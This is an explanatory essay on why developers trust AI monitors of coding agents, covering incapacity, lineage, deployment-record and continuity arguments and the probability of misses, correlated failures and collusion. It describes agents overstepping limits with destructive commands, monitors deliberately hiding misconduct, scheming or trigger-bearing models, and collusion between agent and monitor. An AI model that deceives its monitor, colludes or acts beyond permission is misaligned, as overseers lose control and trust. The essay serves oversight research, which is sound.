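# Training history, lineage and deployment record as grounds for trusting an AI monitor

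## AI monitors and the reasons given for trusting them

An AI monitor is a model that reads the actions or written reasoning of another model, called the agent, and reports what looks harmful. The agent is usually newer and more capable than the monitor. Developers rely on monitors more as they let agents write code, run commands and handle accounts with little human supervision. But a monitor is also a language model with its own training history, and a developer who depends on one needs some reason to think it will report harmful behaviour. Many of the reasons given concern the monitor's past: its age and size, the models it descends from, and its behaviour in use.

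### A monitor at work

Programmers now give a good deal of routine work to coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands. Some of those commands cannot be undone. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built for its coding agent, Claude Code. Under manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command. In auto mode, a monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides instead. The agent may read files and edit inside the project folder without a check, but nearly everything else goes to the monitor. The monitor first answers only yes or no, then reasons at length about the commands it flagged. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

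In one example from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible, so under its rules the monitor should block the command.

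This monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose, because a fluent justification might lead it to a bad decision. Other monitors do read the agent's prose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues for reading the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

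Developers give this work to a model mainly because people tire of it. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. For that article, Anthropic had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the monitor's stayed level. These are a company's figures for its own product, and testers in a mock project with nothing to lose probably looked less closely than engineers would on their own systems, but the gap is wide even allowing for that. Anthropic still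 advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Honest and deliberate misses

Anthropic tested the same monitor on a very small sample of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. The quick first pass alone missed only 6.6%, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless commands in ordinary traffic. The second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but also overturned some correct alarms. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

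A monitor can miss misconduct honestly, by failing to notice it, or deliberately, by noticing it and choosing not to report it. Both kinds of miss appear in a log as a harmful command with an approval beside it, but they call for different remedies. A developer can measure honest misses by planting known bad commands and counting how many the monitor flags, and can reduce them with clearer instructions or a more capable model. These steps may not work for deliberate misses, because a monitor acting to help the agent succeed would report planted commands that it recognised as a test, and a more capable monitor would recognise more of them.

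An outsider would struggle to tell some of a monitor's honest mistakes from deliberate failures. When an agent argues that a harmful command is harmless, the monitor may fail to report the command because it believes the argument, which is an honest mistake, or because it accepts that staying silent would serve its own goals, which is deliberate.

A monitor counts as trusted when its developer judges it very unlikely to hide misconduct on purpose. This judgment does not cover competence, so a trusted monitor may still miss half of the misconduct it reviews.

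*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four ways to argue that an AI system is safe to deploy, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service vouches for him (deference). Monitoring is a form of control, but the paper also requires a trustworthiness argument for the monitor itself, which it calls a watchdog. The developer has to show that the watchdog would behave well even if it had the chance to misbehave.

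It is hard to show that an AI monitor is trustworthy. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), inability arguments, which claim that a system is not capable of causing harm, are relatively well established, while control, trustworthiness and deference arguments still lack established methods. The easiest alternative to justify is therefore a monitor too weak to cause harm, but it may also be too weak to monitor well.

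### Arguments from a model's past

The incapacity argument holds that some models are too weak to deliberately overlook misbehavior consistently without being caught. To do so, a monitor would have to work out that it is watching a real agent and not sitting a test, judge that silence serves some aim of its own, and keep that aim hidden through training and testing, all without writing down reasoning that somebody might read. A weak model would make a mistake at some point, and over thousands of trials somebody would have caught it. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of the argument, proposing that developers may trust weaker models because these have undergone long testing or are incapable of pursuing a hidden goal.

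Anthropic (2025) made the same kind of case at length in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which it assessed as an agent rather than a monitor. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than a few tens of minutes of independent work, and it could not reliably hide its reasoning even when testers told it to. Anthropic reasons that if the model had attempted elaborate sabotage, it would have failed visibly often enough for staff to notice. Anthropic also thought it very unlikely that the model was faking its weakness, partly because reliability had improved gradually from one model to the next. To fake it, a model would have had to jump quickly from real unreliability to high reliability, and have both the skill and the inclination to hide the change.

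The incapacity argument applies only to a monitor's deliberate misses, and weakness makes honest misses more likely. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) paired four language models in sixteen combinations. One model wrote an explanation supporting a wrong answer to an exam question, and the other judged the question with that explanation in view. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from near 70% to 20%, where guessing would have given 50%. Less capable judges were misled more often, with a moderate correlation. The models are old and the sample is small, so the direction of the result matters more than its size.

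A weak model is not necessarily honest. *DeepSight* (2026) compared openly available models on three tests of honesty, and those with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did worse than larger ones on all three, for example 0.67 against 0.80 on DeceptionBench. This finding does not refute the incapacity argument, which requires only that a weak model cannot keep up a lie. But the argument may not hold in the future. *Safety cases for frontier AI* predicts that inability arguments will fail as systems grow more capable, and developers who want fewer honest misses will always have a reason to replace a weak monitor with a stronger one.

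Another argument for trusting a monitor is based on its lineage. Lineage is what a model shares with others by descent: its starting weights, its training data, its training methods, and the teacher or grader models that shaped it. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training. If an agent and its monitor share a lineage, a fault in the agent's training may also have occurred in the monitor's. A monitor from another family, or preferably from another developer, was trained on different data and shaped by different people's choices, so the same fault is unlikely to recur.

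This argument bears on both honest and deliberate misses. For honest misses, the concern is correlated failure, where two models fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict. Clymer and colleagues warn that watchdogs with similar training data may make similar mistakes. They propose using different data, and say developers can easily check by experiment whether this has worked. For deliberate misses, the concern is collusion, where a monitor and an agent act together to hide misconduct. A developer who doubts an agent has the same reason to doubt a copy of it used as a monitor, and two copies with the same hidden aim might collude without communicating, since each could guess what the other would do.

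Choosing a monitor unrelated to the agent gives limited protection. Even unrelated models read the same text when one monitors the other, and Clymer and colleagues call the case for independence between an agent and its watchdog "particularly dubious" because of these shared inputs. An unrelated monitor may also have faults and aims of its own. The lack of relation is a reason to think that these differ from the agent's, but not that they are absent.

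Another ground for trust is the deployment record, which covers what people know of a model's behaviour in real use and how closely anyone looked. Users put a widely available model into situations that no tester thought of. If it had a habit of deceiving them, some would complain, post the evidence or report it to the developer. Anthropic argues that bad behaviour its tests had missed would very likely surface as surprises after release, and that its earlier models had shown no clear shift between testing and use. In a footnote, it concedes that a model might have dangerous goals but not yet believe it is in a situation where acting on them makes sense. Anthropic dismisses this possibility for its models of the time because it would require implausibly strong awareness of their circumstances. The argument from the deployment record therefore depends on the incapacity argument, and it weakens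 as models get better at recognising their situation.

It is also harder to learn what a monitor let through than what it stopped, because somebody else has to find what it let through. Anthropic reports three harmful actions that its monitor stopped inside the company. In one, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of running software) and had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of processors. Catches like this are evidence of competence. When Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those under the monitor and 6.3% of those under manual approval. A model did the grading in this comparison.

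New models have no record, so developers use the continuity argument that a new model will probably behave like similar predecessors that behaved well. Anthropic wrote that it would have worried somewhat more about hidden capabilities in Opus 4 if it had not already deployed models of similar design, training and scale. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists experience with prior models among its background expectations and treats secret keeping as a capability to assess separately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's summary of a later Anthropic risk report, says the company's earlier models are assumed to behave similarly because they were trained similarly.

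The continuity argument is that a monitor deserves trust because it shares training with a well-behaved predecessor. It can apply to competence as well as good conduct, but it cannot be stronger than the predecessor's record. It also conflicts with the argument from separate lineage, in which training shared with the agent is a reason for doubt, since within one developer's family the predecessor and the agent may well be the same model or close relatives.

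### Three kinds of untrustworthy model

The value of a clean record depends on the kind of bad behaviour a developer fears. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to use models safely without trusting them, have outlined three kinds of untrustworthy model.

Some misaligned models would plan ahead, keeping track of whether they are being tested, behaving well to win a position, and acting when they expect to succeed. Such a model avoids incidents on purpose, so a clean record is weak evidence that it can be trusted. A model that thinks about its plan all the time may still reveal some of that thinking, particularly if people search its written reasoning under many different conditions.

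Other models would carry a hidden trigger. They behave normally, with nothing to conceal, until a rare signal appears. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outsiders could plant a trigger in internet text that later becomes training data, or that a malicious member of the developer's staff could train it in. Unless the signal appears in ordinary use, years of good behaviour would not reveal the trigger. A model's small size offers little reassurance, because a model doesn't need to be good at strategy to react to a signal that somebody else chose. Lineage matters more, since an agent and a monitor trained on the same tainted data could respond to the same signal at the same time.

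The third kind of model has no plan but misbehaves when an opportunity arises. If asked about its intentions, it might sincerely describe itself as harmless because it has not yet had a tempting enough opportunity. This is the kind that a deployment record is most likely to expose, provided that the deployment included real opportunities to misbehave and someone was checking. A chat assistant that answers questions about cooking and tax has had few such opportunities, whereas the same model used as a monitor would have one whenever an agent attempted something harmful.

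These kinds have no sharp boundaries between them, and it may be more useful to ask how often a model thinks about working against its overseers, which can vary by type of task. A model might scheme when it writes software but never in conversation, and its good record in conversation would then not show that it can be trusted to review code.

### Three candidates for one post

Suppose that a developer has built a new coding agent and must choose a monitor for it from three candidates.

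The first monitor is one of the developer's own older models, which has been in public use for a long time without a serious incident. Its deployment record is a reason to trust it, and so is the incapacity argument if the model is weak enough. But the public mostly used it as an assistant rather than a monitor, the new agent is much more capable, and the two probably share training data and methods.

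The second candidate is a small new model that is cheap enough to run on every command. Its size supports the incapacity argument, but it has no deployment record. The developer trained it partly on the agent's outputs, so it is familiar with the agent's habits but may also have learned the agent's faults.

The last candidate comes from a rival developer. It is about as capable as the agent, so it should have fewer honest misses, but the incapacity argument barely applies to it. The main reason to trust it is its separate lineage, which the agent's developer has to accept largely without proof, because the rival does not disclose everything that went into the training and both companies may have used the same public text. The rival's model has also been in public use for some time, but the rival holds the complaints and internal logs that would show how it behaved.

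## What probability theory says about clean records and shared failures

The developer's own older model has the longest history of use of the three candidate monitors, with no known serious incidents. A clean record puts an upper limit on how often a system fails. Engineers who assess aircraft software, nuclear safety systems and driverless cars have studied that limit since at least the early 1990s, and much of what they found applies to AI monitors. But they did not have to consider whether a system might hide its faults on purpose, and that possibility needs a separate calculation.

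### The rule of three

Suppose that a system goes through n trials and fails each one with the same probability p, whatever happens in the others. The chance of a completely clean run is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high failure rates. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

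(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failures is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, a system may still fail as often as once in 100 trials, and after 3,000, once in 1,000.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a true rate above the bound would get through the trials cleanly at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. The probability that a particular system is safe also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the trials, a distinction that *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats as basic.

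The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Given the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 275 million miles at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. By 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate about two hundred times the human one.

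A larger fleet shortens the wait. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars would cover the distance in six weeks, and concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". A language model in public use resembles the larger fleet, since thousands of copies can run at once and a monitor may complete a million reviews quickly. It is therefore usually harder to tell which reviews tested the monitor at all than to collect enough of them.

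Even a large number of trials is too few to show that a system meets a very demanding reliability target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After one year without failure, it has a 1 in 2 chance of running for another year without failure and a 1 in 10 chance of running for nine more. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and the observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for a billion more.

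Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

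AI monitors are nowhere near these levels. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code missed 17% of the real overreaching actions in the company's tests, so establishing a rate of one honest miss in a thousand would be great progress, and a few thousand well-chosen trials would be enough to do it. The older pessimism matters more for deliberate misses, where a single case might do lasting damage, so the tolerable rate is low.

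### What the assessor believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who wants high assurance from a feasible amount of testing has to start with strong beliefs, and that these need a scientific basis. Bayesian statistics can combine such beliefs with a record. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the trials, then revises those probabilities using the results. But hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities the assessor started with.

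Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this problem. The assessor makes only a limited claim, for example 90% confidence that a car meets its engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε. Many different sets of prior beliefs fit that claim. The method searches all of them for the one that gives the least support to the conclusion. After a clean record, the worst case puts the favourable 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the highest acceptable rate p, where a bad car would find it easiest to look good. If θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal, the confidence that its failure rate is no more than p after n clean miles is at least

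θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With p set at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it, a 90% prior confidence reduces the distance needed from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, while a 10% prior confidence raises it to 476 million. Two careful assessors can therefore need amounts of evidence that differ by a factor of seven, solely because their prior confidence differs. No amount of clean driving can justify a claim that the car is better than its engineering goal, because the assessor began with no belief about rates below that goal.

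Prior confidence in a car can come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified separately. A developer choosing an AI monitor has nothing comparable, so the prior has to come from the model's weakness, its training or the behaviour of related models. A deployment record therefore cannot replace those arguments.

The same method can test the continuity argument. Zhao and colleagues imagine that one version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and that the company then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version had to drive. It needs more because the assessor had good reason to think the old version met its engineering goal, but believes only that the new one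 is probably no worse than the old. Past a certain point, a longer record for the old version makes the new one harder to approve, because the most sceptical explanation is then that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is not.

A series of well-behaved predecessors gives limited assurance about the next model. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. For someone who starts from ignorance, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after five good models in a row there is still a 14% chance that the sixth will go wrong. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and that the new product may have an important feature that the earlier ones lacked.

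### The assumptions behind the bound

The rule of three assumes the system does not change. A monitor changes when its developer retrains it, rewrites its instructions or adjusts its suspicion threshold for blocking a command. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to make them worse as better. Strictly, the count of clean trials restarts from zero after each change, unless the developer has separate grounds to think the change did no harm.

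The conditions of use also have to stay the same. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and in 1993 nobody knew how to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another. For a monitor, the agent it watches is a large part of the environment. When the developer replaces that agent with a more capable one, the monitor faces different commands and mistakes and more persuasive explanations, even if the monitor itself has not changed.

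Independence between trials is hard to guarantee. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Their analysis allows for an assessor who doubts that outcomes are independent. In the most sceptical case, confidence in the monitor rises at first as the clean run gets longer, then falls, eventually towards zero. Stable conditions can produce long stretches in which even a poor monitor makes no mistakes, and a very long clean run starts to look like one of these. An agent that spends a year on routine maintenance may give its monitor only one such stretch, however many commands the monitor reads.

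Finally, the rule assumes that every failure is detected. In the car, when the monitor allows a manoeuvre, recordings of the next few seconds usually show whether it was right. When it intervenes, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe stop does not prove that stopping was necessary. Salako and Muhammad's model assumes that these judgments are correct. For an AI monitor, uncertainty about such judgments is much of the problem. If it approves a command that plants a subtle weakness in a program, the program may run normally for months before anyone finds the weakness, and it may never be found.

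Records also need to separate false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad compared an assessor who knows only the total number of errors with one who knows which were false alarms and which were misses. With no errors at all, both need the same amount of evidence. After a single error, the amounts they need can differ greatly. An assessor who knows only the total may conclude that a modest amount of further clean operation would restore confidence in the monitor. One who knows that the error was a miss, and who thinks a good monitor might practically never miss, may have to treat it as strong evidence that the monitor is bad. In their most sceptical case, no amount of clean operation restores confidence. A published accuracy figure that mixes false alarms with misses is therefore weak support for trusting a monitor.

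### A million reviews with no known miss

An example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a monitor has completed 1,000,000 reviews, and nobody has ever found misconduct that it let through. If the agent misbehaved in just 100 of those reviews, the other 999,900 contain no information about misses, because a monitor can miss misconduct only where it exists. Applying the rule of three to all 1,000,000 reviews, which would put the miss rate below 3 in a million, is therefore a mistake.

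Suppose also that a miss would come to light only 20% of the time, because most harm of this kind is hard to notice or to trace. If the monitor misses a share m of real misconduct, each of the 100 cases has a chance of 0.2 × m of producing a known miss. The bound then comes from

(1 − 0.2m)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives m ≈ 15%. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of misses that would have come to light if the monitor had missed everything, here 100 × 0.2 = 20. The true miss rate could therefore be about 50,000 times higher than the first calculation suggested, and up to fifteen cases of misconduct could have gone through without anybody knowing.

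Even 15% may be too favourable, because the cases that a monitor finds hard are often hard for people to find later. Suppose half of the 100 cases were subtle, and each miss among them had only a 2% chance of being discovered. If the monitor had missed all 50, people would expect to discover only one miss, and there would be a 36% chance of discovering none, so the clean record would put no useful upper limit on the number of subtle misses.

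In practice a developer doesn't know either input: how often the agent misbehaves or how likely a miss is to be discovered. A developer who knew the first exactly would have little need for a monitor, and knowing the second would require knowing about undiscovered misses. Developers can estimate both by having people closely examine a random sample of approved commands. If every miss were discovered, the bound in the first example would fall from 15% to 3%.

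Testing a monitor on planted cases is more efficient than counting unexamined approvals. A monitor that catches all 1,000 of 1,000 planted bad commands has an honest miss rate below about 0.3% on commands of that type. Even Anthropic's small test on real actions is more informative about honest misses than a million unexamined approvals. The monitor missed about nine of 52 cases, which puts the miss rate between roughly 9% and 30% by a standard calculation for small samples. Neither method works as well for deliberate misses.

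### Clean records and intent

We can use Bayes' rule to work out what a clean record shows about a monitor's intent. A deceptive monitor here means one that would deliberately overlook misconduct when it suited its aims. Suppose that before looking at the record, the developer thinks there is a 5% probability that the monitor is deceptive, and that an honest monitor would certainly have a clean record. The result then depends on how likely a deceptive monitor is to have a clean record too.

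If a deceptive monitor would keep its record clean 90% of the time, the probability that this monitor is deceptive falls to

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

The clean record barely changes the probability that the monitor is deceptive. If a deceptive monitor would keep its record clean only 1% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.05%, a hundredfold reduction. The record and the prior are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of the assumption about how well a deceptive monitor can avoid exposure, which is the incapacity argument.

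The length of a clean record cannot by itself show whether a monitor is deceptive. Suppose a monitor has had 4,600 opportunities for deception on which a slip would have been noticed. If a deceptive monitor slips once in a thousand opportunities, it has about a 1% chance of still having a clean record. If it slips once in 44,000, the chance is about 90%. To judge which slip rate is closer to the truth, a developer needs evidence from outside the record, such as experiments in which researchers train or instruct a model to deceive and then count its mistakes.

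Deceptive monitors also probably differ in how often they slip. The 5% prior, again for illustration, might consist of a 4% chance that the monitor is deceptive and clumsy and a 1% chance that it is deceptive and never slips. A long enough clean record rules out the clumsy kind but not the kind that never slips, so the probability of deception settles at about 1%, however many clean years follow. A model with a hidden trigger belongs to the second kind until its trigger appears.

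Honest monitors also make mistakes, which further weakens a clean record as evidence of honesty. An honest monitor might have a 60% chance of getting through the period without a known error, and a deceptive one a 90% chance because it took more care. In that case, a clean record would raise the probability of deception from 5% to about 7%. Nobody has shown that deceptive monitors would be more careful. But a record is evidence of honesty only if an honest monitor would be more likely to produce it than a deceptive one, and a developer should be able to explain why that is so.

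### Two models failing on the same case

The argument from separate lineage concerns pairs of models. One such pair is an agent that writes unsafe code because it does not see the flaw and a monitor that approves the code for the same reason. Another is two monitors that read the same command. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' failure rates, the chance that both fail on the same case is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

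The first term is the chance of a joint failure if the two models fail independently, and the second adds the effect of correlation. Here φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no outcomes, which is zero when the failures are unrelated and one when the two models fail on exactly the same cases. The formula follows from the definition of φ as the amount by which the joint failure rate exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the square root shown.

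Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of misconduct. If they are independent, both miss the same case 0.25% of the time, and the second monitor catches 95% of what the first missed. If the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0.5, both miss the same case about 2.6% of the time, and the second catches less than half of what the first missed. Even a φ of about 0.05 doubles the joint miss rate compared with independence. The effect grows as the individual monitors improve. With miss rates of one in a thousand and a φ of 0.1, joint misses are about a hundred times more common than they would be if the monitors were independent.

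Software engineers met this problem when they tried to build reliable systems from several versions of one program, written by separate teams, with the versions voting on each output. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as about one in a hundred. Testing could not show whether the failures are independent at such low rates, because engineers could test for a century without seeing a joint failure even if joint failures were a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts.

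The assumption that separately written programs fail independently did not hold when experimenters tested it. In the best-known test, which Butler and Finelli summarise, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on average seven times in ten thousand, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini add that using several separately written versions does make a system more reliable than using one, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

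AI monitors fail often enough for developers to measure the correlation between their misses. Two monitors that each miss 5% of 1,000 planted bad commands should both miss two or three of the same commands if their misses are independent, and about 26 if the correlation (φ) is 0.5. An experiment of that size is large enough to distinguish the two cases. Researchers have measured such correlations between language models, but only for unintentional misses.

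### Hard cases and deliberate diversity

Separately built systems can fail together even if their builders never communicate and make no common mistake. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee set out the reason in a mathematical model in 1985. They gave every input a difficulty θ, the probability that a version picked at random from all those that teams might write would fail on it. The average failure rate of a single version is then the average of θ. Two versions developed separately both fail on a given input with probability θ², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals

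(average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance cannot be negative, so the joint rate is never lower than it would be if failures were independent, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when one version fails on an input, the failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of misconduct is plain and each monitor misses 1% of it, while the other 10% is subtle and each monitor misses 41% of it. Each monitor's average miss rate is still 5%, but two monitors with unrelated training would now both miss about 1.7% of all cases instead of 0.25%, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.3. If an agent misbehaved only in subtle ways, both monitors would miss about 17% of its misconduct.

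The result limits the benefit a developer can expect from choosing a rival company's monitor. Separate lineage may remove failures caused by shared training, but failures caused by the difficulty of the task remain. Most of the errors Anthropic's monitor made were about the user's consent, which is often unclear from the text alone, so monitors from other developers may well misjudge many of the same cases.

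Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ for one and θ′ for the other. The joint failure rate becomes

(average of θ) × (average of θ′) + covariance of θ and θ′

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than independent systems would. In the monitor example, suppose a different tenth of cases is subtle for each of two monitors, with no overlap, and each monitor misses 41% of its own subtle cases and 1% of everything else. Each still misses 5% of cases overall, but both miss the same case only about 0.09% of the time, roughly a third of the rate for independent monitors.

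A developer might look for this effect by pairing a monitor that reads only commands with one that reads the agent's reasoning, or by training two monitors on different types of misconduct. Under the probability model, no particular difference is guaranteed to help, because the same cases may be hard for two methods that look different. Counting the test cases that both miss gives better evidence of useful diversity than knowing which companies trained the monitors.

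### The risk when the agent is deceptive

A deceptive monitor does most damage when the agent is deceptive as well. If the agent has nothing to hide, the monitor has little misconduct to overlook. A developer who wants to guard against collusion should therefore estimate the chance that the monitor is deceptive given that the agent is, and not only the monitor's overall chance of being deceptive. The probability that both are deceptive is

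P(agent deceptive) × P(monitor deceptive, given that the agent is)

If each model has an illustrative 5% probability of being deceptive and the two are independent, the probability that both are deceptive is 0.25%. Shared lineage can change the probability that one model is deceptive given that the other is, while leaving each model's own probability at 5%. Let c be the probability that something in the shared training, such as a faulty grader model or tainted data, makes both models deceptive. If that does not happen, suppose each model independently becomes deceptive with probability e. Then both are deceptive with probability c + (1 − c)e².

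If c is 2%, e has to be about 3.1% to keep each model's total at 5%. The chance that both models are deceptive is then about 2.1%, and the chance that the monitor is deceptive given that the agent is rises to about 42%, more than eight times the prior. A developer who examined the monitor alone would still estimate a 5% chance of deception and might find it reassuring. Models from separate developers may still have a small c because they train on some of the same public text. If c is 0.1%, the conditional chance is about 7%.

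The continuity argument depends on the same connection between relatives. In this example, learning for certain that a related model is honest lowers the monitor's probability of deception only from 5% to about 3%, whereas learning that a related model is deceptive raises it to 42%. Shared training therefore makes a related model's honesty modest evidence of the monitor's good character, but it also makes the monitor least trustworthy when the related model is deceptive, which is when the developer most needs the monitor.

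Two deceptive models may not help each other, because their aims may differ. The chance of collusion is therefore lower than the chance that both are deceptive, and probably lower by more when the models are unrelated, since models shaped by the same training are more likely to share aims. This adds to the case for an unrelated monitor, even if the developer knows less about it. If an unrelated monitor has a 10% chance of being deceptive and the developer's own model has a 5% chance, then when the agent is deceptive, the chance stays at 10% for the unrelated monitor but rises to 42% for the developer's model.

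A clean record can reduce these figures, but the size of the reduction again depends on the incapacity argument. The table uses the same illustrative inputs. It assumes that an honest monitor always has a clean record, and that the record dates from before the monitor was paired with the agent.

| What the monitor shares with the agent | Chance it is deceptive if the agent is | After a clean record that 90% of deceptive monitors would keep | After a clean record that 1% would keep |
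|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| A shared cause with probability 0.1% | 7% | 6% | 0.07% |
| A shared cause with probability 2% | 42% | 39% | 0.7% |

A clean record makes even a close relative of the agent fairly safe, with a risk of 0.7%, if deceptive monitors would nearly always slip up. If they would seldom slip up, the record hardly helps, and a related monitor carries almost nine times the risk of an unrelated one.

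## How documents and weight comparisons show which models are related

The illustrative table above shows how strongly the risk of a deceptive monitor depends on what the monitor shares with the agent. To use such figures, a developer has to know what the two models have in common. Whether they come from different families depends on how they were made, and the names of the companies that sell them are weak evidence of that.

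### Five ways for models to be related

A model's weights, or parameters, begin as random values and change during training. Many developers skip the long first stage of training by fine-tuning, which means taking a finished model that someone else has published and training it a little further. Models from different developers are therefore related through their starting weights if one company built on the other's model or both built on a common ancestor. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, with those of Meta's Llama 2 and found that Miqu descends from Llama 2. They found no such link between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, although Meta developed both.

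Most large models also learn from overlapping collections of public web pages, books and code, and choosing a model from a different developer does little to reduce this overlap. Companies filter and mix the text differently, but an error common on the web, or a passage somebody planted there, can reach all of their models.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it also happens between companies. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model, so each version was related to one company's model through its weights and to another's through its training data. DeepSeek announced this, but a developer that distils a competitor's model against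 the competitor's terms has strong reason not to, and outsiders may never learn that the two models are related.

Models can also share graders and data vendors. In reinforcement learning, a grader model scores another model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. If a grader overlooks a fault, that fault could remain in every model it scores. Using a monitor from a different developer avoids a shared grader if each company keeps its grader private, but two companies may buy data from the same vendor or use the same commercial model as a grader.

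Finally, developers read the same papers and copy what works, so models from different developers usually still share methods. This is probably the weakest of the five relations, because the same method can produce different faults when the data differ. Experiments are needed to show whether faults pass from one model to another through any of these relations.

### What developers disclose

A model card is a short technical description that accompanies a model. For openly available models, it usually names the model the developer started from. Zhu and colleagues checked their results against public documentation of this kind. A system card is a longer report on a model's abilities and risks, which developers of closed models often publish. It tends to describe training briefly. It may list public web text up to a certain date, licensed data, work by paid contractors and data the developer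 generated itself, but it seldom names the vendors, the graders or the models that generated the data.

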